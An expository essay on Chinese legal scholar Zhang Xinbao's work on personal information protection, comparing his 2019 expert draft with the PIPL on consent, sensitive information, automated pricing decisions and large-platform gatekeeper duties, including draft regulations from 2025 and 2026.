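# Zhang Xinbao on Personal Information Protection and Data Rules for AI in China

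## Zhang Xinbao's career and his theory of balanced interests

Zhang Xinbao (张新宝), born in 1961, is a Chinese scholar of civil law, the law that governs dealings between private persons, and a professor at Renmin University of China in Beijing. He first studied tort law, the rules on who must pay for wrongful harm, then reputation and privacy, and later personal information law. His main idea in that field is that the law should balance the interests of individuals, businesses and the state by protecting the information that could harm people most more tightly and, in return, letting businesses and the state use the rest more freely.

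Zhang joined the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, a state research institution, in 1986, studied American tort law at Syracuse University from 1991 to 1993, and moved to Renmin in 2002. While at the Academy, he compared French, German, common law and Scandinavian approaches in *A General Clause for Tort Law*. He concluded that a future Chinese civil code should have one general clause on wrongful harm, and he drafted the clause. In *Legislative Models for Tort Law* (2003), he paired such a clause with a full list of specific wrongs. The library catalogue VIAF lists books by him on reputation, privacy, mental injury and torts on the internet, and a volume on the data protection rules of the European Union and the OECD. Li Xiaohui (2020) recounts in *Information Privacy Protection in the New Chinese Civil Code* that Chinese courts first protected privacy as a part of reputation, then as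 an interest, and later as a right of its own.

Zhang's essay "From Privacy to Personal Information" appeared in the journal China Legal Science in 2015, and a model statute followed in 2019. His *Personal Information Protection in Training Corpora for Generative AI* (2024) covers the data used to train AI models.

### Privacy and personal information in Chinese law

Two statutes contain most of China's law on personal information. The Civil Code, in force since January 2021, is the country's general code of private law. Its part on personality rights, which are rights in things like one's name, likeness and reputation, protects both privacy and personal information. The more specialized statute is the Personal Information Protection Law (PIPL). The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, which legislates between the yearly sessions of China's parliament, adopted it on 20 August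 2021, and it took effect on 1 November. In *Highlights and Application of the Personal Information Protection Law*, Wang Liming, a civil law professor at Renmin, explains that the PIPL's private-law rules are special law in relation to the Civil Code, which is general law. A court therefore applies the PIPL first and turns to the Code where the PIPL has no rule. In *China's Emerging Legal Regime for Privacy and Personal Information Protection*, Peng, Shao and Zheng (2023) describe the Constitution as the foundation of both statutes.

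Article 1 of the PIPL states that the law aims to protect people's rights and interests in their information, regulate how others handle it, and promote its reasonable use. Article 4 defines personal information as recorded information of any kind that relates to an identified or identifiable natural person, except anonymized information. Wang Liming reads this definition as wider than the Civil Code's. The Code covers records that can identify someone, and the PIPL also covers records that merely relate to someone already known. For example, a shopping list that identifies nobody when found in the street is a customer's personal information when stored under that customer's account.

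Most duties in the PIPL fall on the "processor", the organization or individual that decides why and how to handle personal information. The English term can confuse readers because European law calls this party the "controller" and uses "processor" for a contractor who acts on the controller's instructions.

Privacy is narrower than personal information. The Civil Code's definition, which Wang Minda and Li Jianbiao (2022) reproduce in *The Economics of Privacy*, covers the peace of a person's private life and the spaces, activities and information that the person does not want others to know. A phone number is seldom private in that sense, since people give it to couriers and colleagues, but it is still personal information. China Daily lists cellphone numbers among the Code's examples, along with addresses, health and whereabouts. Some information is both private and personal, such as a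 diagnosis that a patient has kept from the family. The Code calls this private information, and courts apply the privacy rules to it first, then use the personal information rules for anything the privacy rules do not cover.

The PIPL adds the category of sensitive personal information, which is information whose leak or illegal use can easily harm a person's dignity, safety or property. The statute lists biometrics, religious belief, specific identity, medical health, financial accounts, whereabouts and all personal information of children under 14. Information is private when its owner wants to keep it back, whereas sensitivity depends on what could happen after a leak, so a bank account number is sensitive even if its owner prints it on every invoice. Wang Liming (2022), in *Basic Issues in the Protection of Sensitive Personal Information*, accepts that the two categories overlap but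 argues that the law should still treat them differently.

Scholars disagree about what kind of right or interest people have in their personal information. Cheng Xiao classes it as a personality interest in *Innovation and Development of the Personal Information Protection System in China's Civil Code* (2020). Zhou Hanhua of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences argues in *The Legal Positioning of Personal Information Protection* (2020) that privacy and personal information protection are fundamentally different institutions, which civil lawmakers had forced side by side. He regards control over personal information as a new right under public law. If he is right, a scholar who approaches personal information from privacy and tort law starts with the wrong concepts. The PIPL uses the phrase "rights and interests", which leaves the question open.

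### Two ends, three sides

Zhang's formula is 两头强化、三方平衡, roughly "strengthen both ends, balance three sides". It appears in the foreword to *Personal Information Protection Law (Expert Suggestion Draft)*, a model statute by Zhang and Ge (2019). The "ends" are stronger protection for sensitive personal information and greater use of ordinary personal information. The "sides" are the people the information describes, the businesses that handle it, and state organs. The foreword states all this in one sentence without arguing for it, so the reasoning has to be filled in from other sources.

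In *Towards the Enactment of a Personal Information Protection Law in China*, Zhou Xiaozhi (not Zhou Hanhua) describes what each side wants. Public bodies want information in order to make sensible policy, secure local jobs and respond to natural disasters. Businesses want to know their customers and plan their sales accordingly. Individuals worry that others can identify them ever more easily, and that leaks will expose them to fraud, slander and rumour. Another reason they want control over their information is that it has a market value.

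On this account, the state and business want roughly the same thing, and their interests conflict with the individual's. The state also writes and enforces the rules. Calling this a three-way balance is therefore generous, and how balanced it is depends largely on whether the limits on government are as firm as those on business.

The definitions imply that privacy law alone cannot settle the conflict. It protects what people keep to themselves, but most of what a shop or a ministry holds about them is information they handed over. It also mainly protects against intrusion, which is little help to someone who needs to see their file and have a mistake corrected. Wang Liming had argued in *Redefining the Concept of the Right to Privacy* (2012), three years before Zhang's essay, that the right in personal information should be relatively independent of privacy.

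Distinguishing sensitive from ordinary information can ease the conflict between these interests if most of the danger to individuals comes from a fairly small class of records, and businesses and governments get most of their benefit from the rest. Strict rules for the small class would then barely hinder businesses and governments, and freer use of the rest would do individuals little harm. The argument depends on this assumption about where harm comes from, which could be false.

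Cai Chang and Zhang Yaling (2019), in *Defining Personal Information in the Civil Code*, also recommended dividing personal information into sensitive and ordinary. Peng Chengxin and Yang Siyi (2020), in *On the Hierarchy of Rights in Data, Information and Privacy*, thought the division unnecessary because privacy already covers sensitive information, and judges should draw the boundary between privacy and personal information case by case. The bank account number on the invoice is a problem for their view because its owner has not hidden it, but a thief can still use it.

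Caixin Global (2020) raised a more basic objection in its editorial *Data Protection Law Should Put Citizens Ahead of Business*. It rejected the popular idea of weighing data protection against the digital economy, arguing that the two complement each other. That may well be true of an economy over ten years, because people who distrust apps use fewer of them. But it does not help much in a single dispute where a company wants to keep a record and the customer wants it deleted.

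Xu Ke (2024), in *On the Balancing System of the Personal Information Protection Law*, accepts that protection and use are joint aims of the PIPL but finds that balancing them in practice remains very hard. In Xu's proposal, individuals and processors first reach their own agreements, the legislature then sets an order of values, regulators grade information by context and risk, and courts adjust the result in particular cases. Zhang's formula relies far more on one decision, the sorting of information into two classes.

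### A phone number, a location trail and an inferred illness

A phone number counts as ordinary personal information because it is not among the PIPL's examples of sensitive information, and a leaked number on its own rarely endangers anyone. Zhang and Ge nevertheless devote several articles to phone marketing. They propose a national register of numbers whose owners refuse marketing calls, with Singapore as one model. A business must check the register before it calls or texts for marketing purposes, and each check is valid for 30 days. The rule is sensible, and it does not depend on the distinction between sensitive and ordinary information, because it restricts a harmful use of mostly harmless information.

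Misuse of ordinary information can also cause much worse harm than sales calls. In 2016 swindlers used the personal information of Xu Yuyu, a girl from a poor family who had just been admitted to college, to take all her tuition money. She died soon afterwards. According to Zhou Hanhua, the case led legislators to add personal information to the draft General Provisions of the Civil Law, whose first version had left it out. On most readings, a phone number and a college admission are both ordinary information, but a swindler who had both would know whom to call and what to talk about.

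A location trail is clearly sensitive information. The PIPL names whereabouts as sensitive. Zhang and Ge's definition lists no examples, but it covers information that may endanger a person's safety if leaked, and someone who knows where a woman sleeps and when she walks home could use that to hurt her. The label is broad, though. It also covers many harmless business uses, such as a courier firm tracking its rider during one delivery, because the firm handles the same kind of information as a stalker.

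Wang Yuan (2022), in *Defining the Concept of Sensitive Personal Information*, complains that the PIPL's combination of a general formula and a list gives no clear criteria for deciding which information is sensitive. Wang Yuan would consider five factors: the person described, the processor, third parties, the nature of the information and the purpose of the processing. Under that test, tracking a rider for an hour looks mild, but a year's archive on the same rider looks serious. Wang Liming would keep the statutory test primary and use context to supplement it. That approach is probably easier for businesses, which need to know which rule applies before they collect anything.

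The hardest case is a set of ordinary records that together reveal an illness. Suppose a person stops ordering sugar with their groceries, takes a taxi to the same street every second Tuesday, and buys wide, soft shoes. None of these records is medical, but someone who combines them can make a fair guess that the person has diabetes, and that guess is sensitive health information. A processor who classifies each record separately as it arrives will treat them all as ordinary until they are combined, when much of the damage is already possible.

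Yang Weiqin (2024), in *The Notice and Consent Rule for Sensitive Personal Information*, treats sensitivity and risk as changing over time and concludes that the safeguards must change with them. Zhang and Ge's draft shows why this matters, because it restricts the collection of sensitive information for automated profiling but does not cover profiling that infers a diagnosis from grocery purchases. The two ends of the formula also conflict here, since the more freely businesses use and share ordinary records, the more material there is for inferring sensitive facts.

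### The expert draft

The draft came out of a research project at Renmin's law school, "Important Legislative Questions for Internet Security". Zhang was the project's lead expert, and the National Social Science Fund, a state programme, funded it. The draft was a scholars' proposal, not an official bill, and its stated purpose was to give legislators something to refer to.

The draft has nine chapters and 106 articles. Chapters one to three contain basic provisions, principles and general mechanisms such as standards, certification and risk assessment. Chapter four, on businesses, has 32 articles and chapter five, on government departments, has 21, together half of the total. The remaining four chapters cover supervision, relief for injured individuals, liability and definitions. The draft's structure therefore follows the "three sides" much more closely than the "two ends". The draft addresses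 sensitive information in a short article of principle and a definition, with further rules scattered elsewhere.

The separate chapters let Zhang and Ge fit the rules to each kind of processor. A government department may process information for statistics and research in the public interest, a ground not listed for businesses. To get personal information from a company, a department needs a legal basis, strict internal approval and written notice to the company, and it must normally also inform the person concerned. The exceptions include technical investigation and intelligence gathering, which are probably the cases that worry people most.

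The penalties for businesses and government departments are less even. A business that infringes people's rights in their information can be fined 1 to 5 per cent of its previous year's turnover in China, and in serious cases it can lose its licence. A government department that does the same receives an order from the department above it to put things right, and its officials face discipline in serious cases, or prosecution if the conduct is a crime. Individuals can complain, seek administrative review or sue, but the draft still relies on the state to correct itself more than it relies on companies to do so.

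### From the draft to the enacted law

The PIPL covers many of the same topics but is organized differently. It first sets out common rules for all processors, then gives special provisions for state organs in a section of the same chapter. The *Law of the People's Republic of China on Personal Information Protection (Draft)*, the first official bill, already had the eight chapters of the final text. The legislature opened it for public comment on 21 October 2020.

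| Matter | Expert draft (2019) | PIPL (2021) |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Nine chapters, 106 articles | Eight chapters, 74 articles |
| Businesses | A chapter of their own | Common rules for all processors |
| Government | A chapter of 21 articles | One section on state organs |
| Sensitive information | One article of principle, a definition, scattered rules | A section of its own |
| Individuals' rights | Listed twice, against businesses and against government | One chapter |
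| Transfers abroad | A section in the chapter on businesses | A chapter |
| Very large platforms | No special duties | Article 58 |

Zhang and Ge's draft also differs from the PIPL in substance. It counts information as sensitive if a leak "may" endanger safety or property or lead to discrimination, while the PIPL sets a higher threshold by requiring that harm follow "easily". When information is handled abroad, the Chinese text of the draft protects Chinese citizens, while the PIPL protects people inside China, for example when a foreign company sells to them or analyses their behaviour. The draft's term "information business" covers both a corner shop and a national payment network. The draft imposes deletion duties on platform services and search engines of any size, but its table of contents lists no special provisions for the largest platforms.

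Zhang's documented role is fairly narrow. He co-wrote the draft, and VIAF also lists a published edition with legislative reasons and a commentary on the enacted law. The commentary shows how he interprets the PIPL, but neither book shows that he wrote any of its articles. Attendance at a consultation or an interview in official media would show that officials listened to him or valued his explanation of the law, but not which of its words came from him.

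The texts had common sources, so their similarities cannot fill that gap. Zhang and Ge wrote in their foreword that they had largely adopted internationally accepted principles such as informed consent and purpose limitation, as any competent drafter in 2020 would have done.

China also had an earlier draft, whose history Zhou Hanhua described to DigiChina, a Stanford project on Chinese technology policy, in the interview *Top Scholar Zhou Hanhua Illuminates 15+ Years of History* (2021). The State Council Informatization Office commissioned a team from the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences in 2003. The team finished its draft in 2005 and published its research in three volumes in 2006. The work then stalled, because a government reorganization in 2008 moved the task to a bureau inside a ministry, which weakened the drive behind it, and because the technologies that later made data misuse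 a daily problem had only begun to spread.

Zhou's team had finished an officially commissioned text 14 years before Zhang and Ge's draft appeared, and Zhou took part again in preparing the PIPL. He did not present that bill as his own work either, telling DigiChina that some of its provisions resembled the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation. The rule on "gatekeeper" platforms was added only in the bill's second draft.

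## Consent, individual rights and automated decisions

Suppose a woman books a hotel room in Chengdu through a travel app every other week. She books late, never compares prices and always pays. The app infers this from her account and shows her a room at 1,380 yuan, while a new user sees the same room at 1,200 yuan. Civil lawyers start with what rights or interests, if any, she has in her information, before they consider what she agreed to when she installed the app, which is where most people would look first.

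### What a person holds

The Civil Code leaves unclear whether people have a full right to their personal information or only a weaker interest in it. Article 111, which the legislature first adopted in 2017 as part of the General Provisions of the Civil Law, protects personal information and forbids anyone to collect, use or sell it illegally. Article 110 gives people a "right" of privacy, but Article 111 does not use that word for personal information. Zhang Xinbao studied the 2017 provisions in a 2019 article. Zhang Xiang, a constitutional lawyer at Peking University, cites that article in *The Constitutional Justification of the Right to Personal Information* (2022) for the point that the wording fits both readings, so interpretation alone cannot settle the matter.

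Whether the law treats personal information as a full civil right or as an interest can greatly affect how it is protected. A full civil right, modeled on ownership, gives its holder exclusive control and can be enforced against everyone. The law usually protects an interest only against certain kinds of wrongful conduct. Zhang Xiang quotes Yang Lixin, who wants a full right because anything less protects people too little. Cheng Xiao prefers an interest, arguing that too strong a right would hold back the flow of data and new technology.

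Zhang (2021) largely avoids this choice in *On the Structure of Personal Information Rights and Interests*. He divides these rights and interests into a core and a set of claims that protect it. The core consists mainly of human dignity, the safety of person and property, and the freedom and secrecy of communications. The protective claims let people agree or refuse, know what is happening to their information, see and copy it, have it transferred, corrected, supplemented or deleted, and ask for an explanation. On this account, the traveller's claim to see her file is a means of protecting the core, because she cannot tell whether the app threatens her dignity or safety until she knows what it has recorded.

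Zhang also argues that these rights and interests still bind companies and state organs after they obtain the information. The individual keeps partial control of the data a company holds until the company anonymizes them.

Zhang leaves financial value out of the core, so the traveller cannot demand a share of what the app earns from her profile. It is less clear whether the core covers the extra 180 yuan she paid. "Safety of property" clearly covers theft from her bank account, but it may not cover money she chose to pay. She could also argue that the app violated her dignity by treating her as a set of habits to exploit. But that is a strong claim to make about a hotel bill, which is one reason a specific rule on prices is useful.

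### Private law, public law and the Constitution

Ding Xiaodong (2018), a colleague of Zhang's at Renmin, doubts that private law can do much to protect personal information. In *Difficulties and Solutions in the Private-Law Protection of Personal Information*, he argues that an exclusive right would make ordinary gossip unlawful, since people rarely ask permission before talking about someone else, but would do little against companies. Ding describes a person who shares some information with a small circle. One company collects it in the normal course of business, partly anonymizes it and sells it, and another uses it for targeted marketing. Each step may look harmless by itself, and the person can hardly tell who did what.

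Ding also thinks Chinese scholars have misread foreign law. American and European data statutes restrain governments and organizations that process information on a large scale, but do not give people a general right against everyone else. He would rely on consumer law, which favours the weaker party, and on public regulation of risk. Mei Xiaying (2022) similarly argues in *Social Risk Control or the Protection of Individual Interests* that controls should match the size of the risk.

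Zhang Xiang instead derives a right to personal information from the Constitution. He points out that the third draft of the PIPL added the words "in accordance with the Constitution", and he bases the right on the clauses on human dignity and on the freedom and secrecy of communications, read in light of the general clause on human rights. The right applies primarily against the state, but it also obliges the state to protect people from companies. Because Chinese courts do not strike down statutes as unconstitutional, the right would have to take effect mainly through legislation and the interpretation of ordinary law. He finds the PIPL weak at enforcing the right against the state, because a state organ that breaks the law's rules faces only an order to correct the matter and internal discipline.

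Zhang Xiang also criticizes Zhang Xinbao for writing that a person's right to agree or refuse shows their power to control the information. Zhang Xiang thinks control is the wrong model, because information about a person arises in dealings with others and is not something that person made alone. He would ask instead whether someone's conduct seriously hinders a person's free development. The criticism applies to what Zhang Xinbao says about consent but not to most of his framework, which already centres on dignity and safety. Zhang Xiang acknowledges that dignity is central to it.

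Zhu Zhen (2022) defends individual rights more bluntly in *Defending the Rights Model*. He argues that information can serve the public and still be the subject of a right, and that some public interests are themselves reasons for having rights. If the state merely has a duty to protect information, a company owes nothing to an individual traveller whose information it handles.

Both camps can find support in the PIPL. Article 44 gives people the right to know about and decide on the handling of their information. Xiao Xin reads this as an unusual kind of right of control in *Analysis and Construction of the Personal Information Right*, while Wang Qinghua (2022) finds the statute markedly public-law in character in *A Systematic Interpretation of the Right to Personal Information*. Cai Peiru (2021) may offer the most workable compromise in *The Right to the Protection of Personal Data in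 EU Law*. Cai would recognize a constitutional right and a civil interest as the substance, and treat the individual claims in the PIPL as procedural. This is fairly close to Zhang's account of a core and its tools, but it adds the state as the main guarantor.

### Agreeing without reading

People usually give companies access to their personal information by clicking "agree". Another 2019 article by Zhang examines the limits of notice and consent when companies collect information, and there is strong evidence that the rule works badly. Ding cites an American study in which 20 per cent of respondents said they read privacy notices most of the time. In another, 4.5 per cent said they always did. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University estimated that an American who read the notice of every website they visited might need 244 hours a year. These figures are old, and people probably overstate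 how much they read. Even a careful reader could not foresee how later recipients would use the information or what they would combine it with.

Consent is often not free either. Cheng Xiao (2021) writes in *On Individual Consent in the Processing of Personal Information* that companies let people choose only between staying and leaving. He cites the Supreme People's Court's rules on face recognition, which bar companies from relying on consent that they forced, bundled with other permissions, or required for a service that did not need the scan.

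China had a particular reason to look for exceptions to the consent requirement. In *Personal Information Protection: From Individual Control to Social Control* (2018), Gao Fuping observed that China was the only country whose statutes made consent a general condition for collecting and using personal information. In the European Union, consent was one of several lawful grounds. Read literally, the Chinese rule required a hotel to get permission before writing down the name of a guest who had just booked.

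Zhang and Ge kept consent as the default in Article 16 of their draft. A business or government department must first obtain consent through a clear statement or action, and silence does not count. Article 30 lists consent as one of six grounds on which a business may handle information, compared with seven grounds in Article 13 of the PIPL.

| Ground | Expert draft, Article 30 | PIPL, Article 13 |
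|---|---|---|
| Consent | Yes | Yes |
| Contract | Necessary to conclude or perform it | The same, plus staff management under lawful labour rules or collective contracts |
| Emergency | Major personal or property interests, where consent is hard to obtain | Public health emergencies, or urgent protection of life, health or property |
| Legal duty | Duties under laws and regulations; lawful orders from an administrative department | Statutory duties and functions |
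| Public information | Within the reasonable scope of its publication | Within a reasonable scope |
| News reporting | Not listed | In the public interest, within a reasonable scope |
| Other cases | Not listed | Where laws or administrative regulations provide |

The Civil Code's Article 1036 also makes exceptions for reasonable handling of information that is already lawfully public, and for reasonable acts that protect the public interest or the person's own lawful interests, as Cheng Xiao (2020) explains in *The Reasonable Use of Personal Information in China's Civil Code*.

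The contract ground matters most for the traveller. The app needs her name and dates to reserve a room, so it does not need her consent to handle them. Lu Qing (2019) argued for this exception in *The Normative Construction of "Consent" Rules in Personal Information Protection*. But the app can reserve the room without knowing that she never compares prices, so it needs another ground for the profile, normally consent.

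Under Article 33 of the expert draft, that consent is invalid if the business has in practice left people no chance to refuse, for example by making agreement to unnecessary processing a condition of the contract, or by hiding it among other terms with no separate choice. Article 16 of the PIPL similarly forbids a company to refuse service to someone who withholds consent, unless the service needs the information. For example, an app breaks that rule if it won't sell a room to anyone who declines profiling.

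The same draft article also weakens this protection. Even without valid consent, it treats people as having agreed to collection if they provided the information and doing so was reasonable in the circumstances. That makes sense when a guest gives the reception desk her phone number. But an app with a badly designed consent form could rely on the same rule, because the user typed in the details herself.

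Article 34 goes further by letting a business change what it uses people's information for, if the change does not significantly increase the effect on them and they have an easy way to refuse. The draft treats them as having agreed until they refuse, which is hard to reconcile with the rule that silence does not count as consent. Feng Kai, in *Review and Reflection on the Opt-Out Mechanism for Personal Information*, accepts opt-outs under strict conditions but warns that they shift the burden onto individuals and weaken their control. Lu rejects tacit consent as a general rule for ordinary information, but also rejects requiring express consent for everything.

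Zhang has two partial answers to the objection that exceptions weaken control. First, Article 34 does not apply to sensitive information, which he wants to protect more strictly. Second, in his 2021 account, a company must still honor people's claims to see, correct and delete their information after it has been collected. But someone who never read the notice is unlikely to send a deletion request.

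The objection is stronger where the state needs no consent. Zhao Hong (2022) argues in *The Application and Limits of Notice and Consent in Government Duties* that people then lose most of their control over their information, so courts and officials must take the tests of necessity and purpose seriously. Luo Chenxin (2023) finds in *Review and Improvement of Informed Consent Rules* that practical problems with consent continued under the PIPL. Luo proposes a further exception to consent for companies' legitimate interests, and more supervision by regulators. A travel app would call profitable pricing a legitimate interest, so it would be unwise to adopt the exception before the supervision is in place.

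Scholars also disagree about what consent is. Lu treats it as a declaration of intent, the kind of act that forms a contract. Cheng treats it as permission that makes an otherwise wrongful intrusion lawful, like a patient's consent to surgery. Cheng's view fits the PIPL better, because Article 15 lets people withdraw consent at any time, without giving a reason. The traveller can stop further profiling based on her consent by withdrawing it, but this does not make earlier profiling unlawful.

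This is also why Cheng is sceptical of Zhang's 2020 formula, "free for most, paid for some". Cheng doubts that people could still withdraw consent whenever they liked if it became part of a trade. The worry seems justified, because an app operator that gave the traveller a discount in return for her profile would want the discount back if she withdrew her consent.

### From a profile to a price

Chinese courts dealt with commercial profiling well before the PIPL. In *Zhu Ye v. Baidu*, which Gao describes, the search company used cookies to record a woman's browsing, inferred her preferences and placed matching advertisements on the pages she visited. The trial court found that Baidu had infringed her rights because she had not expressly agreed and Baidu had not warned her properly. The appeal court reversed the decision, holding that the cookie records were not personal information and that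 implied consent was lawful. It would be much harder to argue that the travel app's records are not personal information, because its user has logged in under her own name.

Article 39 of Zhang and Ge's draft covers automated analysis, defined as automated processing that assesses things like a person's work, finances, health or hobbies. A business that wants to use the results to decide on credit, insurance, a job or something of similar weight must explain the purpose, scope and content of the processing and obtain consent. A person who has not consented can demand that a human intervene, or refuse to be bound by the decision. Other articles require a risk assessment beforehand and a notice that automated decisions may occur.

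This approach still depends heavily on consent, and Article 39 has no rule on prices. Being charged more for a hotel room is probably not comparable to being refused a loan. The traveller would learn from the notice that the app might make automated decisions about her, and she could ask to see her information, but she would have no clear ground to object to the 1,380 yuan.

Article 24 of the PIPL requires any processor that uses personal information for automated decisions to make the decisions transparent and the results fair. It also forbids unreasonable differences in price or other terms of trade. These duties apply whether or not the person consented to the profiling, so a price can be unlawful even when consent made it lawful to build the profile.

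The word "unreasonable" is difficult to apply. A fare that rises for everyone as the plane fills up is not a problem, and a published discount for new customers is probably acceptable too. A surcharge based on one woman's habit of not checking other sites looks much worse, because it has nothing to do with the cost of the room and works only while she does not know about it. But the app could present the same price gap as a welcome discount of 180 yuan for the new user. A court would then have to examine how the app set both prices, because it could learn very little from the label alone. Zhang Xiang suggests that differential treatment by algorithms may involve the constitutional right to equality, but that right does not determine which differences are reasonable either.

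Under a separate rule in Article 24, a company that uses automated decisions to market or push content to users must also offer an option that does not target personal characteristics, or an easy way to refuse. The traveller can therefore switch off personalized hotel suggestions. It is less clear that this covers the price of a room she searched for herself, because a quote in reply to a search is not obviously marketing. An app could turn off the suggestions but continue to use its pricing program.

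Under the last part of Article 24, a person can demand an explanation of a decision that has a major effect on their rights and interests, and can refuse a decision made solely by automated means. Gao traces the comparable European rule to human dignity, since letting a system decide about people without a hearing treats them as objects. The traveller could probably use this right if the app's lending service refused her credit, but probably not over 180 yuan. Article 48 gives her a weaker alternative, because it lets anyone ask a processor to explain its rules for handling personal information. The explanation might be general, though, and tell her only that the app "uses booking history to improve offers".

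Anonymization leaves another gap. The app could study millions of anonymized bookings to learn which habits go with a willingness to pay more. Zhang Xiang points out that people cannot use their rights to object to profiling based on anonymized information, because the PIPL does not treat such information as personal. Zhang Xinbao's structure also ends the individual's control once information is anonymized. The traveller is protected again only when the app applies the pattern to her account, because that uses information about her.

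Even then, she has to find out that she was treated differently, and she can't tell from her own price of 1,380 yuan what the app showed anyone else. Article 69 of the PIPL helps by requiring a processor that has caused harm to prove that it was not at fault, but she must first have some evidence of the different treatment. A regulator can demand the pricing records, and a consumer association can compare quotes from a hundred phones. Ding wanted consumer associations and prosecutors to bring such cases in the public interest. Although Zhang and Ge relied on consent, they also gave joint lawsuits and public interest litigation an article each.

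## Platform duties and property rights in data

Zhang addressed the difficulty of regulating every app in China in a 2021 article on the special duties of internet "gatekeepers", published while the legislature was still working on the PIPL. Yin Yuhan (2025), in *The Role and Mechanism of the Personal Information Gatekeeper*, relies on Zhang's article for the main practical argument. Apps handle personal information unlawfully so often that agencies cannot check them all, and agencies are slow to respond to new tactics. A few large companies already stand between the apps and their users, and they can control many apps at once at a lower cost.

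Zhang points to app stores, mobile operating systems and platforms that host mini-programs, which are small apps that run inside a larger one. Suppose a torch app tries to copy its users' contacts but its privacy notice does not mention them. An app store can reject the app for that omission, the phone's operating system can refuse it access to the address book, and if it is a mini-program, the host can remove it. Alipay, the payment app, had such rules before the PIPL took effect. Its penalties for mini-programs that collect unnecessary information or resell it range from a warning to termination.

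Zhang calls this "agent-style" regulation because the state appoints private companies to stop other people's violations. Yin traces the idea to Reinier Kraakman, who wrote in 1986 about gatekeepers such as law firms and securities dealers, which can block a fraud by refusing their services. Kraakman's scheme works only if the gatekeeper is able and willing to act. Large platforms are clearly able, but their willingness is more doubtful because an app store may earn commission from the apps it is supposed to police and may also sell apps that compete with them.

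### What Article 58 requires

Article 58 of the PIPL, the gatekeeper clause, applies to processors that provide important internet platform services, have a huge number of users and run complex types of business. They must set up a compliance system and an independent body, made up mainly of outsiders, to supervise how they protect personal information. They must write open, fair and impartial rules for the businesses on their platforms, and stop serving any that seriously break the law on personal information. They must also publish regular reports on how they protect that information.

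The legislature added the clause at the bill's second reading, after suggestions from government departments and experts. That version contained only the independent body, the duty to cut off serious offenders and the public reports. Two later revisions added the platform rules and the compliance system. Yin traces the earliest public hint of the clause to a 2019 conference talk by Yang Heqing, then an official in the legislature's economic law office, who recommended that companies regulate themselves as part of a shared effort. Zhang's article therefore belongs to the debate around the clause, but its timing is not evidence that the clause came from him.

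In 2022 Zhang wrote a second article, on the independent supervisory body, which Yin cites for the view that a platform's own compliance system can extend supervision to many smaller processors. Yin treats the duty to cut off serious offenders as only the legal minimum. The independent body then has to supervise the platform itself. Its members should resemble outside directors, with no other post in the company and nothing that could affect their judgment. Tencent tried something similar in December 2018, when it invited 14 experts and scholars to act as privacy observers.

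### Supervisors or dominant firms

Scholars disagree about why the law singles out these companies. One view is that they are private supervisors of the businesses on their platforms. The other, which underlies the European Union's Digital Markets Act, is that they are dominant firms whose own power over data needs restraint. Hardly anyone in China defends the second view openly, but Yin finds it implied wherever scholars borrow from the European statute.

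Zhou Hanhua borrowed a good deal in a 2022 article, which proposed sorting platforms by whether they control a key channel, then grading them by users and market value. He thought a gatekeeper clause would be incomplete if it did not cover the abuse of data. He also wanted to bar gatekeepers from collecting and using personal information across their different services. Yao Zhiwei reads all four duties as duties to supervise others, partly because a large company that is not a platform would otherwise have lighter duties than a platform that handles information in the same way.

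Yin sides with Yao and objects to the European criteria. The Digital Markets Act uses turnover and market value because it is a competition statute, and those figures help show dominance. They are a poor measure of how many apps a company can check. The stricter reading also fits badly with the rest of the PIPL. The law already gives everyone a right to have their information transferred, so a special transfer duty for gatekeepers would repeat it. It also lets any processor share information with the person's consent, so a ban on sharing between a gatekeeper's own services even with consent would contradict it.

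Yin both criticizes Zhang's work and draws on it. Yin places Zhang's 2021 article among those that treat gatekeepers as supervisors, yet criticizes it for using European factors such as economic scale, network effects and indispensability. Yin then cites Zhang's 2022 article to argue that user numbers matter more when the aim is to police businesses on a platform or protect consumers. Yin also returns to Zhang's three checkpoints to define "important" services. User numbers should reflect how often and how long people use a service, and how much data outside businesses draw from it, while complexity of business is only a supporting test.

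The drafting history favors Yin's reading of what the legislature intended, but the worry about platform power remains. Yin concedes that a platform which competes with the businesses it hosts may abuse its supervisory role, and suggests restraining it by having regulators approve its rules on personal information. Yin would also have regulators summon a gatekeeper for a talk before fining it, and would not make it liable for damages merely because it supervised badly. If the torch app stole a user's contacts, the user would have to sue the app's developer or show that the platform was at fault under ordinary tort law.

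### The draft rules of 2025 and 2026

Article 58 gives no numbers and little detail on how the independent body should work. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the main internet regulator, published draft rules on these bodies in September 2025, nearly four years after the PIPL took effect. Wang Xiaoyu (2025) reports in *Draft regulation boosts personal data protection* that the committees would monitor the handling of sensitive information, transfers abroad, responses to security incidents and whether the company makes the corrections regulators order. MLex's *China drafts rules for personal-data oversight committees for large platforms* (2025) adds that the draft covers the external members' qualifications, terms and dismissal, and the committee's reports to regulators. The rules on dismissal are probably the most important of these, since the committee would soon lose its independence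 if the company could remove critics at will.

In November 2025 the Administration and the Ministry of Public Security published a second draft, the *Provisions on Personal Information Protection by Large Online Platforms*. In August 2026 the Administration merged both texts into the draft *Provisions on Personal Information Protection by Large Personal Information Processors*. Public consultation closed on 7 September 2026, and the merged text still appears to be a draft.

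| Matter | November 2025 draft | August 2026 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Companies covered | Large online platforms | Large personal information processors |
| Size | 50 million registered users or 10 million monthly active users | Information on at least 10 million people |
| Other factors | Important or varied services; serious national harm if data leak | Important or varied services; major effect on security, the economy, society or public health |
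| Selection | Regulators publish a catalogue | Companies assess themselves and apply; regulators publish the list |
| Officer in charge of personal information | Chinese national in management, with five years' experience and a veto | Member of management who can object and report to the regulator |

The change of name from "platforms" to "processors" matters because a company, such as a hotel chain with 30 million members and several lines of business, could meet the August definition without hosting anyone else's apps. Covering such companies answers Yao's concern about equal treatment, but they cannot be gatekeepers in Zhang's sense because they have nobody to supervise. The regulator is turning a clause about gatekeepers into a set of rules for anyone who holds a great deal of personal information.

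The officer also loses the veto under the August draft, but can object to a risky decision and go to the provincial regulator if the company ignores the objection without good reason. The supervisory committee therefore has more to do, and the officer must report to it regularly. According to Caixin's *China Proposes Independent Privacy Oversight Committees for Big Tech* (2026), external experts would make up most of each committee.

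Some of the August rules address gaps in Zhang's own framework. A company that combines ordinary records must protect the result as sensitive if it meets the PIPL's definition of sensitive information. The rule would cover a guess that a user has diabetes, based on grocery orders and taxi rides, but only after the company has combined those records. Users could also delete marketing labels that a company attaches to them, such as "never compares prices".

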